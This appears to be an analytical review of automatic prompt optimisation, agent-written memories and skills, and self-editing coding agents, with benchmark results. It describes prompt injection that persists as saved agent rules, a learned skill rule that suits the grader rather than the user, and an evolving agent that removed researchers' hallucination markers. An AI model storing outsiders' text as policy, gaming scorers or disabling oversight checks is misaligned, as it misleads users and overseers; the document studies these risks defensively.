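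The effect of a sentence in a prompt can also be hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that the search looked for prompts that made the model do worse without contradicting the task. The search added harmless-looking trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the formatting instruction instead of giving its answer.

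### GEPA's results on six tasks

The main experiments compare GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Agrawal and colleagues report GRPO results for Qwen3 8B only. Besides HotpotQA and HoVer, the benchmarks test whether a system can follow precise instructions (IFBench), use an outside model without revealing private details (PUPA), and solve mathematics problems (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math).

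| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
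| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| **Average** | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA beats GRPO by six points on average and by 19 points on HotpotQA. GRPO wins by six points on AIME-2025, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. The abstract of the paper Agrawal and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 gives GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 as more than ten percentage points. The lead is that large on some individual tasks, but the average over all six is about seven points with either model.

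The saving in rollouts also depends on how one counts. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA's searches used 3,936 on average, about a sixth as many. The paper's figure of "up to 35x fewer" comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Neither method did well there, since GEPA gained less than two points and GRPO finished below the starting score.

All these searches started from simple prompts, so the table doesn't show how much GEPA would improve a prompt that an engineer had already tuned by hand. Giummarra and colleagues tested this in a pilot on HotpotQA. After 1,290 rollouts, GEPA returned the hand-tuned prompt unchanged.

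### SkillOpt: a few edits at a time to one file

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a skill, a single Markdown file that the agent reads before each task. It restricts each change more tightly than GEPA does, as GEPA's proposer may rewrite a module's whole prompt.

By default, SkillOpt has the agent attempt 40 training tasks with the current file. A proposer reads the failures and the successes in groups of eight, looking for recurring mistakes, and suggests passages to add, delete or replace. It ranks the suggestions and applies at most four, a limit that falls to two as the run goes on. The agent then tries the edited file on a separate selection set, and SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score rises.

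The program stores each rejected edit in a buffer, along with how far the score fell, and shows the buffer to the proposer until the current pass through the training data ends. It then runs 20 tasks twice, once with the file from the previous pass and once with the current file. The proposer compares the results and writes longer-term guidance into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't overwrite.

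Yang, Gong and colleagues limit the edits because an unrestricted rewrite can erase useful rules. The limit also keeps each version close to the last, so the record of rejected edits stays relevant.

They tested SkillOpt on six benchmarks with seven models. Some of the tests ran inside two coding harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. SkillOpt had the best score, or tied for it, in all 52 combinations they tried. The table shows GPT-5.5 without a coding harness:

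| Task | No skill | Human-written skill | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from search results (SearchQA) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 87.3 |
| Spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Office documents (OfficeQA) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Multiple-choice maths (LiveMathematicianBench) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 43.2 | 66.9 |
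| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 95.5 |

SkillOpt's gains over no skill are largest on tasks with a strict procedure or answer format, such as spreadsheets and office documents. But on those two tasks, a skill written once by an expert already achieves most of the gain, with 31 of the 39 points for spreadsheets and 34 of 39 for office documents. SkillOpt improves greatly on the expert's skill only in mathematics.

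The final files contain only one to four accepted edits and at most 1,995 tokens. The 29-point gain in mathematics came from one edit. Training used between 21 million and 214 million tokens per benchmark.

Some of the surviving rules fit the marking scheme more than the job. One rule in the spreadsheet skill is to write calculated values into the cells even when the user mentions a formula, because the marking program reads only the values. If an office worker later changed an input, the calculated values would not update.

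The evidence for the individual parts of SkillOpt is uneven. Removing both the long-term guidance and the notes that only the proposer sees lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5 to 55.0. Removing the buffer of rejected edits lowered scores by 1.6 points on SearchQA, 4.6 on spreadsheets and 2.4 on mathematics. Removing the edit limit lowered them by 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 points, respectively. But with a limit of four edits, the paper reports a mathematics score of 61.3 in one comparison and 56.5 in another, apparently for the same settings. If the settings were the same, chance alone could account for the smaller effects on that benchmark.

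According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file*, Yang, Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on reliable automatic scoring. For open-ended work, a person or another model would have to judge the results.

### Moving a prompt to another model

The short phrases that OPRO and APE found often lost their advantage on a new model. GEPA's longer prompts did better in the one transfer that Agrawal and colleagues report. Prompts evolved for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Half of that 9.0-point gain came from HotpotQA, where a prompt could help any model by explaining how the two searches relate.

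All of SkillOpt's transfers improved scores, but by very different amounts. A spreadsheet skill trained on GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9.4 points, compared with 11.4 for a skill trained for that model. The same skill raised the score of the smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only 3.0 points, compared with 19.0 for a skill trained for it. Transfers between harnesses varied too. A spreadsheet skill trained in Codex raised GPT-5.5's score in Claude Code from 22.1 to 81.8, slightly above the score with a skill trained in Claude Code, but a mathematics skill moved from Codex to Claude Code added only 1.6 points. Yang, Gong and colleagues moved skills only from larger to smaller GPT models, so these results don't show what happens when a developer switches to another supplier's models.

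Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, did try other suppliers' models and are more pessimistic. They evolved prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 with a simplified version of GEPA, then used them with GPT-5.4-mini, GLM 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task asked for computer-checkable proofs in algebra, and the other used graduate-level science questions.

On algebra, the evolved prompt scored 100% with DeepSeek and raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 61.1%, from 50.0% with the search's starting prompt. It left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50.0%, below the 52.8% from a careful handwritten prompt. The handwritten prompt also did better with GLM 5. Pandey and colleagues conclude that evolved prompts capture tendencies specific to one model. However, each benchmark apparently had only 36 questions, since every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/36. If so, the two prompts differed by a single question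 with Claude.

Prompt text that explains the task or the program probably transfers better to a new model than text that exploits one model's quirks, and most evolved prompts contain both kinds. A developer who changes models can easily check whether the old prompt still helps by scoring it and a plain prompt on the new model.

### Running the search again

Giummarra and colleagues provide the most detailed independent test of both methods. They used the official software with two models running on their own computers, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the edits. They then scored each result on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition maths problems that the searches had never used. The table gives the change in points from a one-line prompt:

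| Task | Model | GEPA | SkillOpt | Handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Maths | DeepSeek | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Maths | Qwen | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA's gains in mathematics and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. With Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA returned the starting prompt. SkillOpt accepted an edit that raised its score on the selection set by 15.6 points, but the resulting skill lost 3.2 points on new questions. With DeepSeek, the accepted edit encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the answer key had "8,211".

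These results don't directly contradict the original papers, because the tests were different. Agrawal and colleagues' HotpotQA program had to search for its evidence, so GEPA could rewrite the instructions for its search queries. Giummarra and colleagues put ten paragraphs containing the evidence into the prompt, so there were no queries to improve. They also ran SkillOpt for two passes instead of four, with smaller batches, and didn't test the spreadsheet and tool-using tasks on which it had done best.

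They also examined GEPA's gain in mathematics with DeepSeek. The new prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and four right answers into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its token allowance before answering. In the other six, it had given the correct answer in a form that the marking program didn't recognise, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected a mistake in the mathematics, though finishing within the allowance is useful in practice.

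A prompt that raises the score can also make the model worse in ways the score doesn't measure. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a GEPA prompt made Qwen3-8B stronger at noughts and crosses, but in 200 games against one opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to six.

Repeating the whole search can also change the outcome. Giummarra and colleagues ran the Qwen experiment twice, and three of the four optimised texts differed between runs. In the first run, SkillOpt beat GEPA in mathematics by 86.4% to 85.2%. In the second, SkillOpt scored 86.4% again, but GEPA scored 90.4%. Server failures affected the first run much more, so the searches alone don't explain the change.

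*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports a wider spread on a task that several agents solved together. It ran three GEPA searches with Claude Opus 4.8 that differed only in their random seed. Two reached a perfect validation score, and the third stopped at 0.55. A developer who ran only the third might have concluded that GEPA doesn't work on that task.

Variation of this size makes it hard to compare search methods. *AdaGEPA* (2026) presents a modified GEPA for tracking what a user has asked for in a conversation. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary GEPA five times and kept the prompt with the highest development score. That prompt beat the modified method's average result at its smaller budget. A developer who can run the extra rollouts may therefore do as well by repeating the standard search as by adopting a newer one.

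## Rules, memories and skills that agents write while they work

GEPA and SkillOpt run before deployment and need practice tasks and a metric. An agent already in use often has neither. The shop's agent sees each customer's message once, and nobody scores its reply. It can still save what it has learned as a note, a rule or a skill, and read that text in later sessions. The saved text then works much like the shop employee's instructions, although often nobody has tested or approved it.

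### Reflexion and Voyager

Two systems from 2023 introduced the main ways that agents write their own memories and skills while they work. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a criticism of its attempt and reads it before trying again. When Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, works out how to do something, it saves the code as a function in a library and calls that function in later tasks.

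Researchers disagree about how long Reflexion's lessons last. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) groups it with methods that build their text for a single interaction and so can't accumulate knowledge. Lin and colleagues count its stored criticisms as memory that persists across sessions. Either way, a criticism of one attempt mostly helps with the same task. To do better on new tasks, an agent has to keep many lessons and manage the collection as it grows.

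### How a model can lose its notes in one step

The simplest way to update an agent's notes is to show the model the old notes and its latest task, and ask it to rewrite them in full. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one such method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no notes.

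Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. Their figures come from one case, so they show that collapse can happen but not how often. The paper also describes a related but slower problem, "brevity bias", in which repeated optimisation gradually produces short, general instructions. In earlier work on generating software tests, for example, several searches kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which contains nothing specific to the software.

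### ACE's three roles and small edits

Zhang and colleagues designed Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) to keep a "playbook" of separate items, so that no model ever rewrites the whole text. Each item holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. In the shop's playbook, item 14 might be "If a search by name finds no account, search by email address", with a helpful count of six and a harmful count of zero.

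ACE divides the work among three roles, and one model can play all of them:

1. The **Generator** attempts a task with the playbook in its context, and marks the items that helped or misled it.
2. The **Reflector** reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from it. It can revise them, for up to five rounds in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.
3. The **Curator** turns the lessons into a small set of new or changed items.

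Ordinary code then merges these items into the playbook, appending new ones and updating old ones in place. It compares items by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after every update or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. A poor lesson can still be added, but it doesn't change the other items.

ACE can run before deployment, going through a set of training tasks up to five times. It can also run during deployment, where the agent answers each task using the current playbook and then updates it.

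Unlike GEPA, ACE has no acceptance gate, which partly explains why it used 357 rollouts on AppWorld while GEPA used 1,434. But without a gate, a wrong lesson takes effect immediately and stays until a later "harmful" mark or correction counters it.

### ACE depends on the feedback it gets

On AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role, ACE did better than the alternatives. The agent's average score was 42.4 without adaptation, 46.4 with GEPA and 51.9 with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Running ACE before deployment raised it to 59.4 when the Reflector could see correct answers and 57.2 when it couldn't. ACE's best score during deployment was 59.5 when it started from a playbook built beforehand, compared with 56.1 when it started without one.

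With both the separate Reflector and the repeated passes through the training tasks removed, ACE still scored 55.1, keeping about three quarters of its full gain over the unaided agent.

The results in finance were less consistent. FiNER asks a model to label terms in company reports with one of 139 categories, and Formula asks it to apply financial formulas. The table gives accuracy when each method updates its notes in use:

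| Method | Correct answers shown afterwards? | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | No | 67.3 | 78.5 |

When ACE had no correct answers to learn from, it made the model worse at FiNER. Zhang and colleagues think misleading signals had polluted the playbook. On AppWorld the agent can learn from whether its code runs, but a wrong category in FiNER produces no error message. The shop's agent is closer to FiNER because some of its mistakes go unreported. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain, but a stranger who receives somebody else's refund won't report it.

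Zhang and colleagues argue that models do better with long, detailed playbooks than with summaries, and that the length costs less than it seems to. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider had already processed and cached 91.8% of the input, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. They accept that some tasks, such as HotPotQA, need only brief guidance. Anthropic gives nearly the opposite advice for writing Claude Code instructions, because Claude follows specific, concise ones more consistently. Performance can also decline as accepted rules accumulate.

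### Which files the agent may change without asking

Commercial and open-source agents now routinely keep such notes. In Claude Code, the user's CLAUDE.md files can apply to a project, a user or a whole organisation. Anthropic limits Claude's own auto memory to one working copy of a project, so a mistaken note there does less damage. According to BestHub's *Understanding Claude Code's Project Memory*, when a user asks Claude to "remember" something, Claude saves it in auto memory and adds it to CLAUDE.md only if the user asks for that. The `/memory` command shows the user what Claude Code has loaded and opens the files for editing.

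Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, writes its own skills. According to *Skills System*, an unofficial copy of its documentation, one trigger is successfully completing a task with five or more tool calls. In a test for CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, Hermes debugged a machine-learning script and then, without a separate request, saved a skill called "data-cleaning-for-machine-learning". A program called the Curator, unrelated to ACE's role of the same name, maintains the growing skill library.

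The official version, Nous Research's *Skills System*, states that the agent can modify or delete any skill in its main folder. Users can turn on a gate that makes such changes wait for approval. The rules for other files depend on where the files are:

| File | Usual author | Can the agent change it without asking? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude | Yes, unless the user turns the feature off |
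| CLAUDE.md | The user | Claude normally edits it at the user's request |
| Skills in Hermes's main folder | Nous Research, the user or the agent | Yes, unless the approval gate is on |
| Skills in a shared folder outside Hermes | The user's team or other tools | Yes, if Hermes can write to the folder and the approval gate is off |
| Skills inside a software project | The project's developers | The Curator never changes them |
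| Skills in Hermes's own source code | Contributors to Hermes | Human reviewers check changes before release |

The shared folder is the least obvious risk. If a team keeps one set of skills for several AI tools, one person's Hermes could rewrite a skill that everyone's tools then load. Nous Research warns that listing a folder as external doesn't protect it, and recommends restricting the file permissions. Nous Research is stricter with contributed skills (last row), and its reviewers reject those that break its authoring standards. Warp, which makes software for coding with agents, also has people review changes to its skill files.

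OpenClaw is another open-source agent that can change itself. Lin and colleagues call it "evolution-augmented" because self-modification is an addition to its design, and they call Hermes "evolution-native" because self-modification is central to its design. They divide an agent into five parts and its updates into five stages, which gives 25 places where an attack could enter. By their count, Hermes's design exposes 3.5 times as many of these places as OpenClaw's.

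### Thirty rewrites with no feedback

An agent that can rewrite a skill at any time might improve it or slowly make it worse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, isolated the effect of rewriting by withholding the tasks, results and scores that SkillOpt's proposer sees. They gave a model only an expert's skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to find problems and improve the text. The model then rewrote its own version, and so on for thirty rounds.

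Six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.7-Plus, rewrote skills and then worked as agents using their own rewritten versions. The main test was SkillsBench, a set of 87 automatically checked tasks in fields such as finance and software engineering. The average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after thirty. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite, but after thirty all six had lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points.

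Most of these figures come from a single run of each task, and chance alone can move such a score by several points. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the whole benchmark 16 times with GPT-5.6-Luna. The rewritten skills did worse every time, by 13.2 points on average.

To find out what the skills had lost, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's. They divided the experts' skills into 6,605 items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and a model judged which items appeared in the ten. If an item appeared in all ten, the model would have written it anyway, while knowledge that appeared in none probably came only from the expert.

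Averaged over SkillsBench and two sets of logic and medical questions, 84.2% of the items that the model would have written anyway still had their full meaning after thirty rounds of rewriting, compared with 23.1% of the expert-only items. The first rewrite removed many of the expert-only items, and they rarely came back. The skills as a whole also became more similar to the ones that the model had written from the topic alone.

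Guo and colleagues then put the lost items back, in separate groups, to test whether their loss had caused the decline. The table gives average scores:

| Test | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites | Expert-only items restored | Other lost items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2 | 25.7 | 34.5 | 30.1 | 35.8 |
| LogicBench (logic) | 86.2 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
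| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 89.7 | 78.7 | 83.1 | 80.0 | 84.4 |

Restoring the expert-only items recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost on SkillsBench, twice as much as restoring the others. Even restoring everything left 4.4 points unrecovered, so the text that the models had added or changed may also have done some harm. On the logic questions, the models scored about the same with the rewritten skills as with no skill. On the medical questions, they scored slightly lower with the rewritten skills than the 81.1% they scored without any.

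In a smaller test that resembles the shop more closely, Guo and colleagues had two models rewrite the policies of simulated customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%, even though GPT-6.1-Sol had kept 66% of the expert-only items. A policy can evidently lose most of its value while keeping most of its text, perhaps because many tasks depend on a few exact conditions. For example, the shop's agent could shorten "ask for the email address and the latest order number, and check that both match" to "verify the customer's identity", which looks like a sensible simplification but leaves out the actual check.

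Asking a different model to rewrite the skill may not help. Of the items that one model never wrote by itself, 82% were also missing from another model's attempts, compared with the 48% expected if the gaps were unrelated. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol exchanged their rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the original. Because models' gaps overlap, a second model that reviews an edit may not notice what the edit removed.

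The loss on SkillsBench probably overstates the danger in ordinary use, because its skills are unusually specific. For a task about finding days of flooding, the skills supply the data source, the address of the flood thresholds and working code. According to The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 55.4% of tasks when researchers loaded such skills for it. When it had to search 34,000 public skills that didn't include the tailored ones, it passed 38.4%, only three points more than with no skill. Because these skills help so little, rewriting them would remove less benefit.

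Rewriting a skill blind thirty times is also harsher than what most products do. Hermes normally writes a skill after doing a task, so it has some evidence of what worked. But Guo and colleagues note that Hermes edits skills by default without testing the result, and their first round shows that even one untested rewrite can do significant harm.

One proposed method marks the expert-only items in place without changing the text, and gives the agent a short instruction to copy the marked items into its plan word for word. This raised the SkillsBench pass rate for all six models, by an average of 4.8 points. However, four of the six gained three tasks or fewer out of 87, which could easily be chance.

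Skills still need updating, because the tools and websites they describe change. Soatto (2026), in *When Agent Skills Go Stale*, found that after such a change, once-helpful skills could lower performance by more than ten points compared with having no skill. His remedy is to replay checks saved from earlier successful runs. If a check shows that part of a skill no longer fits, the system repairs that part and tests the repair. It rebuilds the whole skill only if the local repair isn't enough. This raised accuracy by up to 67 points compared with using the outdated skill. The checks give the system the evidence that Guo and colleagues' models lacked when editing skills.

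### How an outsider's text becomes a standing rule

An agent reads a lot of text from people who have no authority over it, including customers' emails, web pages and files from other people's projects. Some of that text may contain instructions, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent keeps nothing between sessions, the effect normally ends with the session. But an agent that writes its own notes may save the outsider's instruction as something it has learned. The harness will then load it next time along with the owner's rules, even if the outsider sends nothing more.

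Suppose the shop lets its agent keep notes, and a customer's message claims that the shop no longer asks for order numbers. The agent records the claim as a change of policy. A week later, when the agent is dealing with a different customer, the note looks like any other note about policy.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to confusing permission to store a piece of text with permission to treat it as an instruction. As text moves from a message to a summary, then to a rule and then to a tool call, it can gain authority that nobody granted. This can happen even when the original text is true and harmless. If the employee once waived the check for a customer she knew, the agent might save that exception as a general rule. Agents can also become less safe by learning from ordinary tasks, which some researchers call misevolution.

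Lin and colleagues tested how easily planted text persists in Hermes. They prepared 40 attacks aimed at the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, or at users' privacy. All 40 persisted through the process Hermes uses to update itself. Its security scanner blocked only one, so it offers very little protection against such attacks. A blocked attack shouldn't persist, so the two figures presumably come from separate checks. The test covers only one product, and an attack that persists may not cause harm later.

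Nous Research's documentation describes that scanner mainly as a check on skills from outside. Hermes ignores the skills in a downloaded project until the user marks the project as trusted. It then scans each skill, rescans it whenever its content changes, and refuses to load it if it looks dangerous. These are sensible precautions against a malicious skill file, but an agent can also read a malicious web page and write the skill itself. Lin and colleagues conclude that having a scanner doesn't mean it adequately covers that route.

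Task scores are unlikely to reveal a planted rule. When Zhang and colleagues fed harmful lessons to ACE, it still did better than the unaided agent unless every update was adversarial. This is reassuring about average performance, but a planted rule that applies only to one kind of refund request might never affect the average.

### Recording where each rule came from

One defence is to store the origin of every saved rule with the rule. The record would name the session and the source, which might be the owner, a customer, a web page or the agent's own conclusion. Ordinary code could then refuse to load a customer's claim as policy until the owner approved it. The code should make that decision because a model may follow a rule even when it is labelled "source: customer".

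Hermes already does part of this for skills that users install from GitHub or another web address. It records the source address, a hash of the exact content, the scanner's findings and the time. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes with almost any edit to the file, so the record can reveal later tampering. Hermes also labels project skills as such in the agent's list. ACE's items would be easy to extend in the same way, since each already has an identifier and counters. Zhang and colleagues note that people can read a playbook and remove outdated or incorrect information.

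Recording where each rule came from would also protect good rules. Without that record, a model tidying the shop's page would see two overlapping ownership rules and no reason to keep both. If the refund rule had a note about the fraud that prompted it, the model or a reviewer would at least have a reason to hesitate before deleting it.

The method has limits, since an owner's rule can be wrong and a web page can be right. Origins also become harder to follow when a model merges several notes into one skill, unless the skill records the sources of all of them. If one of those notes turns out to be an attack, deleting it doesn't remove the skill, so the owner has to find everything the agent derived from the note, including copies in other agents' files. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found plenty of work on blocking bad text before it takes effect, but little evidence on repairing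 what an agent has already built from it, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

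## Agents that rewrite their own code

A note or a skill changes what the model reads. Code also controls what the tools can do, how much of a long output reaches the model, and when the agent treats a task as finished. An agent that edits its own code can change all of these, including the tools it will use for its next edit. Researchers hope that these improvements will build on one another. So far there is good evidence that agents can improve their own code, but much weaker evidence that the improvement speeds up.

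### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the theoretical ancestor of these systems, can rewrite its code only after proving that making the change now will bring more reward than continuing to look for other changes. Part of the program searches for these proofs, using a formal description of the machine's code, surroundings and reward. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because of this comparison, which stops the machine from accepting a small gain that it could prove to be worse than waiting. However, the machine will miss any good change whose benefit it cannot prove.

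Nobody can prove that a change to a language-model agent's code will improve the agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from ACE's) gives the example of adding a code-search tool or a test runner to a coding agent. Both sound helpful, but their effect depends on the model's training, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Practical systems therefore rely on test scores, but they can still get stuck, because an edit that raises the score now may block a better design later.

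### What the early systems could edit

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes some code and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs. The improver can change, but the model's weights, the tasks and the scoring functions stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues object that the skills these tasks measure don't always match the skills needed for self-improvement.

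Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Hu, Lu and Clune, uses a meta-agent, which is an agent that writes other agents in code. It tests each new agent on a benchmark and uses the result when writing the next. Any part of the new agents can change, but the meta-agent stays the same, so it can get better at designing agents only by reading earlier results.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, removes the separate meta-agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the agent as editing its own full Python codebase. After each round of tests, the best version so far makes the next edit. One of its sub-agents studies the earlier results and proposes an improvement, and another implements it. The benchmark, the model weights and the rule of building on the best version stay fixed. That rule is simple, but it discards versions that score badly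 at first and might have led to better ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also edits its own code, but it can return to almost any earlier version. It begins with one coding agent, which has a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite a whole file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agent in the main experiment. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive of earlier agents.
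2. Show a model the record of a task the parent failed, and have it propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent implement the proposal in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
5. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

To choose a parent, DGM gives each agent a weight based on $\alpha$, the share of tasks it solved, and $n$, the number of its children that can still edit code:

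$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The left-hand factor favours high scores and the right-hand one favours agents that DGM has rarely built on. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
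| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

B is the most likely parent although A scores higher, and C still has a reasonable chance. Letting lower-scoring agents become parents helped in practice. On one benchmark, the eventual winner's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their own parents.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnosed each parent's failures, although the paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs. o1 read the parent's code, the log of one failed task, the attempted solution, and the hidden tests with their results. It then described one improvement in the form of a GitHub issue, and the parent implemented it. The instructions to o1 required a change that would help with any codebase. Since o1 had seen the hidden tests, a proposal could have leaked answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and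 edits and found no sign of this, although in a separate experiment an agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect hallucinations.

Testing is the main expense, so DGM tests agents in stages. A new SWE-bench agent first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. Testing on 60 of the harder tasks cost about $350, and a full run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

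### How much the Darwin Gödel Machine improved

The harder tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues in open-source Python projects, where an agent's fix has to pass hidden tests. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has shorter exercises in several programming languages, and the agents tested on it used a different model, o3-mini. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the winning agent did noticeably better on the tasks that had helped to select it. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the SWE-bench winner on the full benchmark, so 50.0% is probably somewhat too high as well.

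Many of the successful edits added features that engineers had already built into other coding agents. For example, the agent changed its editor so that it could show selected lines and replace a single passage. The agent also began to attempt a task several times and use another model call to choose among the attempts.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of DGM with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
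|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, no edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: always edit the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edit the best-scoring version, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive matters most, since the system made almost no progress without it. Self-editing added about ten points on each benchmark, but a version with an editor that never improved still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench. The advantage of self-editing is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the paper reports repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

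The transfer tests gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench. But when the Polyglot agent, evolved with o3-mini, ran on two Claude models instead, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements are general, but gains this small hardly support the claim. With the starting agent, both Claude models already scored more than twice as high as o3-mini, so the edits may mostly have fixed problems that only o3-mini had.

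All these results date from 2025 and used models that are now several generations old. SWE-bench Verified has also lost much of its standing since then. OpenAI published it in 2024 as a subset of 500 problems that people had checked were solvable, then audited it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems audited, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. These flaws affect DGM's absolute scores more than its improvement, because the starting agent used the same model and faced the same tests.

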